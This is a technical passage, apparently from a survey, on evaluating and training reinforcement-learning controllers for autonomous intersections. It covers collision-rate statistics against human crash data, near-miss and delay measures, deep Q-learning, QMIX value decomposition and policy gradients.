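*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After 100 episodes without a collision, the upper limit on the collision rate is 3%. Lowering it to 0.03% takes about 10,000 such episodes.

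The formula assumes independent episodes, and the MAPS episodes are not fully independent. Lifshits and colleagues drew them from the same 72 layouts they used in training, which consist of 18 hand-made designs in four rotations each. A hundred random draws cover about 54 of the 72 on average. The tested policy makes no random choices and the two cars outside its control hold a constant speed, so a repeated layout probably replays the same run. The clean result is strong evidence about those layouts but only weakly supports conclusions about others.

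Vehicles in the same episode are not independent, since one crash or jam affects all the vehicles behind it. Error margins should therefore be based on the number of episodes, even when the rate is per vehicle. If 2 of 50 episodes have collisions, the collision rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. Even a very long test measures only one trained network, and training again from a different random seed gives a different network with its own collision rate.

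### The same controller in different traffic

In *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fan (2025) varied the conditions in a simulated network of 14 intersections. Some intersections had fixed-time signals. At the others, self-driving cars within 30 metres chose whether to stop or go, following a policy Fan trained with a form of deep Q-learning. Simulated human drivers made up the rest of the traffic, and the self-driving share ranged from about a fifth to four fifths.

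Fan ran each setting 100 times for 1,000 seconds in the traffic simulator SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) and reported the percentage of vehicles that collided. The figures below are averages over the four shares of self-driving vehicles.

| Intersections without / with signals | 7,897 vehicles | 5,911 vehicles | 7,897 vehicles, no left turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 2 | 0.93% | 0.54% | 0.47% |
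| 10 / 4 | 1.02% | 0.85% | 1.68% |
| 8 / 6 | 1.24% | 1.13% | 1.03% |
| 6 / 8 | 1.83% | 1.31% | 1.78% |
| 4 / 10 | 2.52% | 1.84% | 1.28% |

With a quarter fewer vehicles, the average collision rate over all 20 settings also fell by a quarter, from 1.51% to 1.13%, so the number of vehicles that collided fell by about 44%. This is roughly the expected drop if collisions depend on how often two vehicles meet, since the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of vehicles.

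Results were less consistent across individual settings, with the rate falling in 13 and rising in 7. Six of the seven rises came with self-driving shares of 60% or 80%. Fan trained separately for each setting, so chance differences in training may explain some of this inconsistency.

Networks with fewer signals had fewer collisions on average. Replacing left turns with straight-on movements also reduced collisions overall, as the number of conflict points would suggest. But in the network with four signals, the collision rate rose at every share of self-driving vehicles, possibly because the diverted vehicles added traffic at other intersections.

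The collision rate ranged from 0.118% to 3.39% across all the settings, a factor of nearly 30, so a collision rate means little unless the traffic volume and layout are also given. The rate also depends on which vehicles are counted in the denominator. Fan divides by the number of vehicles that "successfully departed from the network". In SUMO a vehicle departs when it enters the network, but the phrase could also mean vehicles that left it, and in a jammed run the two counts can differ widely.

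### Crash rates of human drivers

Intersections account for roughly a quarter of US traffic deaths and half of traffic injuries, according to FHWA's *About Intersection Safety* (FHWA is the Federal Highway Administration). Per vehicle, though, crashes are very rare. Caltrans' *2024 Crash Data on California State Highways* (2026), from the state's transport department, gives these average rates for intersections with four or more approaches, in crashes per million vehicles entering:

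| Control | Urban | Suburban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or yield signs on some approaches | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Four-way stop | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Signals | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The averages come mainly from crashes between 2015 and 2019 and cover only state highways. Engineers tend to put signals at busier intersections, so the averages don't show that signals cause crashes.

At an urban intersection with signals, the rate of 0.33 crashes per million vehicles means one crash for every three million. The MAPS test had 500 vehicles, five in each episode. Its upper limit of 3% of episodes is equivalent to three crashes per 500 vehicles, or 6,000 per million. To bring the upper limit down to 0.33 per million, a controller would have to get about nine million vehicles through without a crash. At 100 vehicles per episode, that would take about 91,000 episodes, even if each vehicle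 counted as an independent trial.

Fan's lowest collision rate, 0.118%, is 1,180 vehicles per million, or 590 crashes if each involves two vehicles. Even if every vehicle passed through all 14 intersections, the rate would be about 42 crashes per million entries, more than 100 times the urban figure for intersections with signals.

Rates like these can rank controllers within one simulator, but they don't predict crash rates on real roads, so they don't show that the learned policy drives 100 times worse than people. In the same study, the network with signals at ten of its 14 intersections and mostly simulated human drivers had a rate of 3.14%. By the same conversion, that is about 1,100 crashes per million entries, more than 3,000 times the rate for real drivers at urban signals.

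The official figures also come from police crash reports, whereas a simulator can record every contact. They include quiet nights, whereas Lifshits and colleagues designed every layout so that paths conflict. Of the crashes at urban signals, 48% injured or killed someone, but a simulated collision rate usually doesn't show how severe the collisions were.

National crash totals offer a rough comparison for rates per vehicle-hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that there were 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 2024, over 3,294 billion vehicle miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or about 56 per million vehicle-hours at an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour. The rate of 0.02 per vehicle-hour in the example above equals 20,000 per million vehicle-hours.

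### Near misses

FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) points out that safety problems take a long time to detect from crashes, because crashes are infrequent and random. Near misses are far more common, so researchers can learn more from the same number of episodes by measuring how close vehicles came to colliding.

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and path. For a car closing on the one ahead, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. For crossing paths, suppose vehicles 1 and 2 would reach the conflict point in $t_1$ and $t_2$ seconds at their present speeds and occupy it for $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ seconds. If the two periods overlap, the TTC is $\max(t_1, t_2)$, the time until the later vehicle arrives. If they don't overlap, the vehicles would not collide and the TTC is infinite.

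Post-encroachment time is the measured time between one vehicle leaving the conflict point and the next one entering it. If a car clears the point at 10.0 seconds and another enters at 10.8, the post-encroachment time is 0.8 seconds. The second car may have braked hard at the last moment, or it may have adjusted its speed 50 metres back for a planned close pass. TTC helps to distinguish these cases because it is very short just before the hard braking, but infinite for the whole final approach if the car adjusted early.

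The minimum gap is the smallest distance between the outlines of any two vehicles during an episode:

$$g_{\min} = \min_t \, \min_{i \neq j} \, d_{ij}(t).$$

Cars in a queue stop within a couple of metres of one another, so the figure is useful only for vehicles on conflicting paths. It also depends on how often the simulator records positions. If it records them once a second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves 10 metres between records, and two cars could overlap without it appearing in the data.

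FHWA's list of measures for conflict points also includes the vehicles' speeds and the difference between them, which indicate how severe a crash would have been.

Near-miss measures come from the study of human drivers, and their usual thresholds may not suit connected vehicles, because a good controller deliberately sends vehicles through in quick succession. A gap of 0.8 seconds may be reasonable if both vehicles follow their plans to within a tenth of a second, but it is dangerous if either can be a second late.

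### Travel time, waiting time, delay and throughput

Measured delay depends on the definition used. In SUMO's *TripInfo*, travel time is the time from when a vehicle enters the simulated network until it reaches its destination. Waiting time includes only the time it spends at or below 0.1 metres per second. "Time loss", SUMO's measure of delay, includes all the time it loses by driving below its ideal speed.

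Waiting time is a poor measure for AIM, which often slows vehicles down instead of stopping them. A car that crawls for 30 metres at 1 metre per second takes 30 seconds, instead of the 3 seconds it would take at 10 metres per second. Its delay is 27 seconds, but its waiting time is zero because it never stops.

Delay can also build up outside the simulated area. When an approach road is full, SUMO holds new vehicles back and records their wait separately, as departure delay. A full measure for vehicle $i$ is therefore

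$$D_i = (T_i - T_i^{\text{free}}) + w_i,$$

where $T_i$ is its travel time, $T_i^{\text{free}}$ the time it would need if unobstructed, and $w_i$ its wait to enter. Without $w_i$, a controller that blocks its approaches looks better than it is.

Mean delay can hide one vehicle's very long wait. If 99 vehicles lose 2 seconds each and one loses 200, the mean is about 4 seconds. Reporting the longest delay, or the delay that 95% of vehicles stay below, makes long delays easier to spot.

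Throughput is the number of vehicles that leave the intersection per hour. It distinguishes between controllers only when traffic is heavy. If 600 vehicles arrive per hour, every controller that keeps a queue from building up has a throughput of 600. High throughput also doesn't show that a controller is safe. Han and colleagues, citing OpenCDA-MARL, a benchmark for learned intersection control, write that models with high throughput can still carry a significant collision risk.

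### Vehicles that never finish

Suppose controller A gets 70 of 100 vehicles through before the test ends, in 30 seconds on average, and controller B gets 98 through in 35 seconds. Judged by finished trips alone, A is 5 seconds faster. If each unfinished vehicle counts as 300 seconds, the averages become

$$\text{A: } \frac{70 \times 30 + 30 \times 300}{100} = 111 \text{ s}, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{98 \times 35 + 2 \times 300}{100} \approx 40 \text{ s}.$$

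The 300-second penalty is arbitrary, but B ranks ahead with any penalty above 47.5 seconds. The 30 stranded vehicles had probably already waited longer than that, so the ranking is fairly secure, though the size of the gap depends on the penalty chosen.

This mistake is easy to make, because by default SUMO writes trip records only for vehicles that arrive. SUMO's *Statistic Output* warns about it and gives a fairer total:

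$$N_{\text{in}}\,(\bar{T} + \bar{w}) + N_{\text{out}}\,\bar{w}_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $N_{\text{in}}$ is the number of vehicles that entered, $\bar{T}$ and $\bar{w}$ are their average travel time and wait to enter, and $N_{\text{out}}$ is the number still outside at the end, with average wait $\bar{w}_{\text{out}}$. Unfinished trips count only if the user switches on the option to include them. Even then, a vehicle that entered ten seconds before the end adds only ten seconds of travel time, however long its full trip would have taken. A better test stops adding vehicles at some point and lets the roads empty, with a time limit in case they never do.

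SUMO can also "teleport" a vehicle that has been stuck too long, removing it from the jam and putting it back farther along its route. The vehicle may then count as having arrived, so studies should report the number of teleports alongside the completion rate.

Leaving out crashed runs also distorts average crossing times. When Isele and colleagues compared action sets, they averaged crossing times over successful runs only, so the short average for the "wait or go" car with obstacles 30 metres away excludes the many runs in which it crashed.

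### How close a policy is to the best one

None of these measures shows how much better a policy could have done. In August 2026 Han and colleagues proposed to score a policy by comparing its choices with those of a near-optimal planner. Their planner uses Monte Carlo tree search. From a given traffic state, it simulates many sequences of joint actions, spends more effort on the promising ones, and estimates the value $\hat{Q}(s, a)$ of each joint action $a$. The method then turns these values into probabilities:

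$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\hat{Q}(s,a)/\kappa)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\hat{Q}(s,a')/\kappa)}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ determines how strongly the reference favours the best action. A small $\kappa$ puts nearly all the probability on it, and a larger one leaves room for good alternatives. The score of a learned policy $\pi_\theta$ is

$$M = \exp\left(-\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right),$$

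which equals 1 if the two agree exactly and approaches 0 if the policy ignores an action that the reference favours. Suppose the reference gives going a probability of 80% and waiting 20%. A policy that splits them evenly scores 0.82. One that waits 99% of the time scores 0.04, although it might never have a collision.

Han and colleagues tested the score on a 250-metre stretch of four-lane road, not at an intersection. They scored steering and speed decisions separately. With a simple network, policies trained with QMIX averaged 0.66 for lane changes and 0.77 for speed; with a more elaborate network, they averaged 0.76 and 0.84. Over time, the policy with the elaborate network mostly kept its speed or accelerated, regardless of traffic, and matched the planner's choice for a single vehicle only 34% of the time. In another experiment, vehicles rewarded too heavily for predictable behaviour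 learned to slow down and stay put, and their speed score fell sharply.

The score does detect excessive waiting, but it depends on the quality of the planner used as its reference. The planner maximises a reward function, so if that function penalises collisions too lightly, a policy can score 1 by taking the same bad risks. The planner's search may also miss good options, because five vehicles with nine actions each have 59,049 joint actions and the planner used only 1,200 simulated sequences. The planner also uses the full traffic state, so a vehicle with only its own observations can lose points for lacking information.

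The score also depends on $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is very large, the reference spreads its probability almost evenly, and a policy that acts at random scores close to 1. Han and colleagues' own training method averaged 0.97 and 0.99, and its joint score stayed above 0.91 in the episode they tracked, yet its joint action matched the planner's only 16% of the time. Many joint actions may have been about equally good, or the reference may have scored poor actions too highly.

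For a handful of vehicles at an intersection, a solver can find the schedule with the least total delay. Researchers can then report how many seconds of delay the learned policy adds to that minimum.

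## Value-based methods: deep Q-learning and value decomposition

The planner that Han and colleagues use as a reference estimates the value of each joint action by searching ahead from the current traffic state. A value-based method learns such estimates during training, so on the road a vehicle only has to choose the available action with the highest estimated value. Most value-based controllers for intersections build on deep Q-learning.

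### How deep Q-learning works

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the agent's observation as input and outputs one number per action, the estimated return $Q(s,a;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts. With probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate.
2. The simulator returns a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The program stores the record $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer.
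3. The program draws a random batch of records from the buffer and computes a target for each one, using a second network with weights $\bar\theta$:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \bar\theta).$$

4. It adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average of $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$ over the batch.
5. At fixed intervals it copies $\theta$ into $\bar\theta$. Between copies this second network, the target network, stays unchanged.

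Suppose a car at the entrance chooses once a second between going and waiting. It uses the MAPS rewards of +50 for crossing, −300 for a collision and −5 for any other step, with a discount factor of 0.9. It estimates a value of 21.5 for going and 21 for waiting, so it would go. The buffer holds a record in which the car waited instead, lost 5 points and saw a gap open. For that next state, the target network gives 40 for going and 30 for waiting. The target is therefore $-5 + 0.9 \times 40 = 31$, which is 10 above the current estimate for waiting. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way, to 22. Waiting now ranks above going, so the car will wait next time.

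In another record, the car chose to go and crashed. The crash ended the run, so the target is just −300, and the estimate for going drops from 21.5 to about −10.7. A safe crossing, with a target of 50, then raises it by about 6 points. Over many records, the estimate settles near the average outcome, which is 22 if 8% of entries end in a crash. Because a single crash moves the estimate so far, a buffer with too few or too many crashes misrepresents the risk.

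This arithmetic treats the estimates as entries in a table. When a neural network updates its estimate for one state, it also changes its estimates for similar states, and states one second apart are very similar. Without a target network, raising the value of waiting would tend to raise the target too, and the estimates could keep raising each other. The buffer keeps the network from learning from records in order. Successive records from one approach are nearly identical, so the network would otherwise keep adapting to the latest car.

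Random exploration lets an agent discover actions it undervalues, but it makes learning harder when several vehicles share an intersection. If eight vehicles each act at random 5% of the time, at least one of them does so in about a third of steps ($1 - 0.95^8$). A vehicle can then crash because another acted at random, and learn to avoid an action that was sensible.

### Double and dueling networks

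The maximum in the target makes the estimates too high. Suppose going and waiting are both worth 20, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The larger of the two is 25 in three cases out of four and 15 in the fourth, so it averages 22.5. Each update passes part of this error back to earlier states. Double DQN reduces it by letting the current network choose the action and the target network value it:

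$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \bar\theta\big).$$

If the current network gave waiting the highest value in the state where the gap opened, the target would use the 30 instead of the 40, and $y$ would be 22 instead of 31.

A dueling network changes the last layer. One part estimates the value of the state, another estimates the advantage of each action, and the network combines them:

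$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a').$$

Subtracting the average advantage is necessary because the network could otherwise add 10 to $V$, subtract 10 from every $A$ and produce the same $Q$. The design helps when the choice of action often matters little, as on an empty approach, because every record there improves $V$ whichever action the vehicle took.

### One learning car at a blocked intersection

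In 2017, Isele and colleagues presented what they describe as a first system to apply DQNs to intersection handling, and tested it in SUMO. In the "wait or go" version, the input was an 18 by 26 grid with the heading and speed of any car in each cell. The network had five outputs, one for going and four for waiting between 0.2 and 1.6 seconds.

The earlier comparison with a time-to-collision rule was not at equal risk, since the rule had no collisions and the DQN had a few. To correct for this, Isele and colleagues varied the rule's threshold and plotted crossing time against collision rate. The DQN outperformed the rule at a comparable level of risk in every scenario. Across the four easier scenarios, it had 7 collisions in 40,000 runs. Much of the gain came from timing, because the rule waited until every car had cleared the path, while the DQN set off if a car in a distant lane was likely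 to be gone by the time its own vehicle got there. The DQN also learned to pass close behind moving cars, which Isele and colleagues said they would not do when driving.

In the tests with obstacles blocking the view, the DQN instead used a dueling network and prioritised replay, which draws the records with the largest errors more often. The time-to-collision rule timed out in 12% to 17% of these runs, while the DQN that could creep almost never did. The learned policy finished more runs but also had the collisions reported earlier, and for a real car a collision is worse than a timeout.

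The policies' success also depended on the road layout. In a separate test with shorter training, a network trained to turn left across one lane succeeded in 98.5% of right turns and 97.2% of straight crossings, but in only 76.3% of left turns across two lanes and 60.7% of crossings of a six-lane road. A network trained on the hardest road succeeded in only 66% to 75% of runs in the other four scenarios.

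### Learning when vehicles need to coordinate

Isele and colleagues used one learner. *DCL-AIM* (Wu, Chen and Zhu, 2019) uses several and combines separate learning with joint control by having vehicles learn when they need to coordinate. *D-HAL* (Li, Wu and He, 2023) describes each vehicle in this method as being in either an independent or a coordinated state.

Using joint values only for vehicles that conflict can greatly reduce the number of values needed. Eight vehicles with three actions each have 6,561 joint actions. If only two of them are heading for the same conflict point, that pair needs nine joint values and the other six need three each, for a total of 27. Wu and colleagues report that in simulation DCL-AIM outperformed first-come-first-served, fixed-time signals and a rule that always serves the longest queue. None of these methods searches for the best crossing order, so the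 result does not show how close DCL-AIM comes to an optimised schedule.

*A Hysteretic Q-learning Coordination Framework for Emerging Mobility Systems in Smart Cities* (2020) combines separate learners with a first-in-first-out queue and compares the result with classical optimal control. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a normal learning rate when an outcome is better than expected and a smaller one when it is worse, because a bad outcome may result from a teammate's random exploration.

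This optimism is risky at an intersection. In the example above, 8% of entries ended in a crash and the value of going was 22. If the learning rate is 0.1 for outcomes better than the current estimate but 0.01 for worse ones, the estimate settles near 47, which would be the correct value if fewer than 1% of entries ended in a crash. A hysteretic learner therefore needs another way to keep vehicles apart, such as a fixed crossing order with enforced gaps.

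### Two time horizons

Gunarathna and colleagues (2022) use a conventional program to set the crossing order and Q-learning only to make each vehicle arrive at its assigned time. A coordinator at the intersection treats the lanes as queues and gives every vehicle an arrival time. Five times a second, the vehicle's network chooses whether to accelerate, brake or do neither. Three of its six inputs describe the vehicle's own speed, distance and remaining time, and the other three describe the car in front.

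The vehicle's two goals, keeping a safe gap and arriving on time, need different discount factors. The control zone is 400 metres long, and Gunarathna and colleagues put the shortest trip through it at 20 seconds, or 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away counts for only 0.003% of its value, so the vehicle largely ignores its arrival time. With a factor of 1, the arrival counts in full, but so does everything the car in front might do. In training, that car changed its behaviour at random every two seconds, so the vehicle stayed far behind it and missed its scheduled arrival time.

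Multi-discount Q-learning gives each reward its own factor:

$$G_t = \sum_{\tau \ge 0} \left( \gamma_{\text{gap}}^{\,\tau}\, r^{\text{gap}}_{t+\tau} + \gamma_{\text{arr}}^{\,\tau}\, r^{\text{arr}}_{t+\tau} \right), \qquad \gamma_{\text{gap}} = 0.9,\ \gamma_{\text{arr}} = 1.$$

A single network estimates the combined return from both tasks. This gives the next state only one value, so a rule chooses which of the two discount factors to apply to it, based on the rewards just received. This worked better than using either factor throughout, and better than two separate networks whose outputs a program combined only when choosing an action.

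Gunarathna and colleagues tested the full system at a four-way intersection with two-lane roads, using the Scalable Microscopic Adaptive Road Traffic Simulator (SMARTS). Every vehicle ran the learned policy. The table gives the average travel time in seconds over a half-hour period. The numbers in brackets show how many vehicles missed their slot by more than a second, where the study reports this.

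| Control | 530 vehicles | 1,080 vehicles | 1,750 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-responsive signals | 77.6 | 235.7 | 543.2 |
| First-come-first-served | 15.2 | 131.5 | 388.6 |
| Queue schedule, heuristic driving | 15.3 (65) | 98.1 (49) | 313.3 (69) |
| Queue schedule, linear programming | 13.9 (1) | 94.9 (66) | 304.4 (51) |
| Queue schedule, multi-discount Q-learning | 13.7 (0) | 92.8 (0) | 302.6 (0) |

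The shortest times cannot be full trips through the control zone, because 400 metres at the top speed of 80 kilometres per hour takes 18 seconds. They may be delays or times over a shorter stretch. The ranking still shows that most of the time saved came from the schedule. With the same schedule, Q-learning was at most about 2% faster than linear programming. Compared with first-come-first-served, it reduced times by 29% in medium traffic and 22% in heavy traffic.

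The learned driving mainly improved punctuality. None of the 3,360 vehicles missed its slot, compared with 118 under linear programming. A missed slot creates a risk of collision, but the study gives no collision count for this test. The network also took less than a millisecond per decision, whereas the linear program took 0.65 seconds on average and up to 3.37 seconds. However, the network was tested in the same simulator it was trained in, while the linear program relied on equations that did not quite match the simulator's vehicles. On real cars, the network would also face a mismatch, between the simulated vehicles it was trained on and the real ones.

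### Surround view instead of a central computer

*A Distributed Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cederle, Fabris and Susto, 2024) does without a coordinator. Each vehicle receives a 48-by-48-pixel colour image of its surroundings from above, with itself in the centre, and keeps the last three images so that movement is visible. In principle, a real car could build these images from its own sensors with existing surround-view technology. The simulator supplies them ready-made, so the test does not cover the errors and blind spots of images built from real sensors.

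The vehicle sets its target speed to either 0 or 15 metres per second. Cederle and colleagues tried more speeds and found that they added complexity without improving performance. They use three double dueling networks, one each for left turns, right turns and going straight. Because the picture is centred on the vehicle, an approach from the north looks the same as one from the east, so all left-turning vehicles can share one network and one replay buffer.

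In training, there is one vehicle on each of four single-lane roads, and each makes one of three turns at random, which gives $3^4 = 81$ combinations. After every 5,000 steps, the program tests the networks on all of them. It then selects each combination for further training with a probability inversely proportional to its return, so the vehicles train most often on the combinations with the lowest returns.

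The tests used traffic of 600 vehicles per hour in another simulator called SMARTS, a multi-agent driving platform that builds on SUMO and is unrelated to the one above. They compared the trained vehicles with vehicles acting at random, three fixed-time signals and two signals that responded to traffic. Average travel and waiting times across ten separately trained sets of networks were well below those for all five signals. The collision rate per vehicle was low but not zero.

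Two of the ten sets had no collisions, and Cederle and colleagues suggest using one of those on the road. Their clean results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because if a test consists of the 81 combinations, a controller that crashes in 2% of episodes has a 19% chance of having no collisions. If all ten sets had that crash rate, we would expect about two clean results by luck alone. Testing the two chosen sets again would show whether they were just lucky.

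The reward can also favour risking a collision over waiting. A vehicle earns 1 point per metre travelled and 10 for finishing, and loses 10 for a collision and 1 for each tenth of a second at a standstill. If it collides with 50 metres to go, it loses 10 points and misses out on another 60. Entering one step earlier saves 1 point, so the break-even collision risk is $1/(10 + 10 + 50)$, or 1 in 70. The MAPS rewards give the same break-even risk, but for saving a whole second instead of a tenth.

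### How value decomposition works

In the systems above each vehicle values its own actions. Value decomposition trains the vehicles on a shared reward while still giving each its own values. A value decomposition network (VDN) adds them up:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(o^i, a^i).$$

As in deep Q-learning, training compares $Q_{\text{tot}}$ with a target, which here includes the team's reward, and adjusts all the individual networks together. Because $Q_{\text{tot}}$ is a sum, every vehicle gets the same share of the error. If a crossing goes better than expected, the estimated value of each vehicle's action rises equally, even if that vehicle was 80 metres away.

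QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network that takes the individual values and outputs $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Further networks compute the mixer's weights from the global state, so the distant vehicle can have a small weight now and a larger one when it arrives. The mixer may combine the values in any way that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every vehicle } i,$$

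which QMIX ensures by making the weights on the individual values non-negative.

Under this condition, raising one vehicle's value never lowers the total, so if each vehicle picks its own best action, the team gets the joint action with the highest $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Eight vehicles with seven actions each then compare 56 values in total, instead of one for each of more than 5.7 million joint actions. After training, the vehicles no longer need the mixer or the global state, so value decomposition is a form of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE).

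### Yielding that a monotonic mixer cannot represent

The same condition rules out some common traffic situations. Suppose two cars reach a conflict point together, and the joint actions have these values:

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −100 | 10 |
| **Car 1 waits** | 8 | 0 |

Car 1's best action is the opposite of car 2's, but $Q_1$ depends only on car 1's own observation and action, so it has to give one of the two actions a higher value. If going has the higher value, the mixer must assign a crash (−100 in the table) at least as high a value as letting car 2 through (8). If waiting has the higher value, the mixer must assign a standstill (0) at least as high a value as car 1 crossing (10). Both contradict the table, so no choice of weights can reproduce it.

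The values the cars learn instead depend on the data. If all four combinations of actions are equally common, the VDN fit with the smallest squared error gives its highest value, 29.5, to both cars waiting. The best fit for a monotonic mixer gives −100 to the crash and 6 to each of the other three combinations. Cars using the mixer's values would therefore avoid the crash, but they would have no reason to prefer a crossing to a standstill.

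The cars can avoid this problem if they observe which of them is nearer and the farther one nearly always waits. Almost all the records then come from the right-hand column, which a monotonic mixer can fit. With these numbers, and car 1 trying both actions equally often, the correct ranking becomes the better fit only when car 2, the farther car, goes in fewer than about 1% of the records. Even a little random exploration can make it go more often than that. If the farther car fails to wait, the nearer car's values still rank going above waiting unless its own observation shows that the other car isn't waiting.

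### QMIX at an intersection

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles at Non-signalized Intersections*, applied QMIX in SUMO. The program controls one vehicle in each of the intersection's eight incoming lanes, while a standard model of human driving moves the rest. Each controlled vehicle chooses among seven accelerations ten times a second. They made several changes to QMIX, including limiting the reward per step and using targets that combine the rewards of several steps. They compared their version with the original and with a single-agent form of PPO, a policy-gradient method.

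| Method and traffic per lane | Collisions in an episode | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Modified QMIX, 150 vehicles per hour | 0 | 13.5 m/s |
| Original QMIX, 150 vehicles per hour | 0 | 11.3 m/s |
| PPO, 150 vehicles per hour | 4 | 10.5 m/s |
| Modified QMIX, 300 vehicles per hour | 4 | 12.6 m/s |

The study reports speeds instead of delays. These speeds imply that, compared with driving at the limit of 15 metres per second, vehicles lose roughly 0.7 seconds per 100 metres with the modified QMIX in light traffic, 2.9 seconds with PPO, and 1.3 seconds with the modified QMIX at double the traffic.

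An episode lasts 20 seconds, in which about seven vehicles arrive in the lighter traffic and 13 in the heavier. Four collisions among so few vehicles would be an extremely high rate, but the simulator counts a collision whenever two vehicles come within 0.2 metres of each other, and may have counted one contact several times. Guo and colleagues also tested the best network saved during training, judged by reward and number of collisions, so the zero counts come from good runs rather than typical ones.

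Two features of the design help explain the collisions. First, eight vehicles at full speed earn the team 8 points every tenth of a second, while a collision deducts 5 points per vehicle, so a two-car crash loses about as many points as the team earns in an eighth of a second at full speed. Second, each vehicle observes only its own position and speed. A rule forces it to brake when it gets too close to another vehicle, but otherwise it relies on timing learned in training and cannot respond to a vehicle that is late.

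QMIXwD, which Chang Huang and colleagues published in 2023, adds demonstrations to QMIX. Vehicles exploring at random rarely cross in an orderly way, so the replay buffer has few good examples at first. QMIXwD therefore pre-trains on recorded crossings. Pre-training minimises the usual error plus a margin term, which penalises the network unless the demonstrated action scores higher than every alternative by a set amount. For example, if an expert waited, and the network values waiting at 21 and going at 21.5, a margin of 2 gives a penalty of 2.5. The penalty falls to zero once waiting leads by at least 2.

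Experts rarely make mistakes, so their records contain few examples of how to recover from one. QMIXwD therefore combines expert data with the vehicles' own experience. Lifshits and colleagues, who rebuilt the method in 2026 as a baseline in the simulator HighwayEnv, used 10% expert and 90% self-generated data. Their version controlled three of five vehicles and, after training for 900 episodes of at most 50 steps each, had collisions in 31 of 100 episodes. It trained for at most 45,000 steps, compared with 1.5 million for Guo and colleagues, so the collisions may be due as much to short training as to the method.

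### Value-based methods in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues sorted 14 reinforcement-learning studies by algorithm in 2023 and found that six used deep Q-learning or its dueling form, more than any other method. They also argued that discounted returns are a poor guide when several cars are crossing, because the safe moments to enter are brief and separate. A small change of speed can turn a good action into a crash, and the safe moments shift whenever another vehicle changes its policy. This objection applies to all reinforcement learning, but it is less serious when the set of actions is small, because a Q-network can compare "go" and "wait" without finding a path between them.

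Researchers still use deep Q-learning for such choices, as in Fan's 2025 study of 14 intersections. They increasingly examine QMIX or try to outperform it, as in the 2026 work of Han and colleagues on scoring policies.

Coordination graphs offer a way around the monotonic mixer. They add a value for each pair of vehicles that may conflict:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i(a^i) + \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}(a^i, a^j).$$

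A pair term can represent all four values in the yielding example. For eight vehicles with seven actions each, linking all 28 pairs requires only 1,372 pair values. However, the vehicles can no longer choose separately and have to pass messages until they settle on a joint action. In *Learning-based cooperative decision-making and control for multiple autonomous vehicles in unsignalized intersections*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues combine local values with such messages and convert the chosen actions into speed commands. They report better safety and efficiency in simulation.

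Q-learning has also become a first stage of training for other methods. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) pre-train a roadside controller's policies on a stored dataset, combining conservative Q-learning with imitation of the recorded actions. Ordinary Q-learning is unreliable on a fixed dataset because the maximum in its target can select an untried action whose value is only a guess. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data. Yu and colleagues then continue training in a simulator with MAPPO, which is on-policy and so could not have used the stored data directly.

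## Policy-gradient methods: A2C, PPO and MAPPO

MAPPO, which Yu and colleagues use in the second stage of training, is a policy-gradient method. Such methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, whereas Q-learning ranks actions by their estimated value. For continuous actions, the network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the program samples an acceleration from it.

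### How returns become a gradient

Take a car at the entrance that goes with probability $p$ and otherwise waits. One adjustable weight, $\theta$, sets that probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A real network has thousands of weights, but the algorithm treats each of them in the same way. The aim is to maximise the expected return,

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a).$$

For a single decision, $\theta$ affects only the probabilities, so the slope of $J$ is the sum of $Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ over the actions. The car cannot compute this sum directly, because it takes one action at a time and never sees what the other would have earned. But $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the sum into an average over the actions the policy actually takes:

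$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big].$$

To estimate the gradient, the program runs the policy, multiplies the observed return at every step of a crossing by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ for the chosen action, and averages the results. The simulator's transition probabilities drop out because they do not depend on $\theta$, so the method can learn from experience without a model of the traffic.

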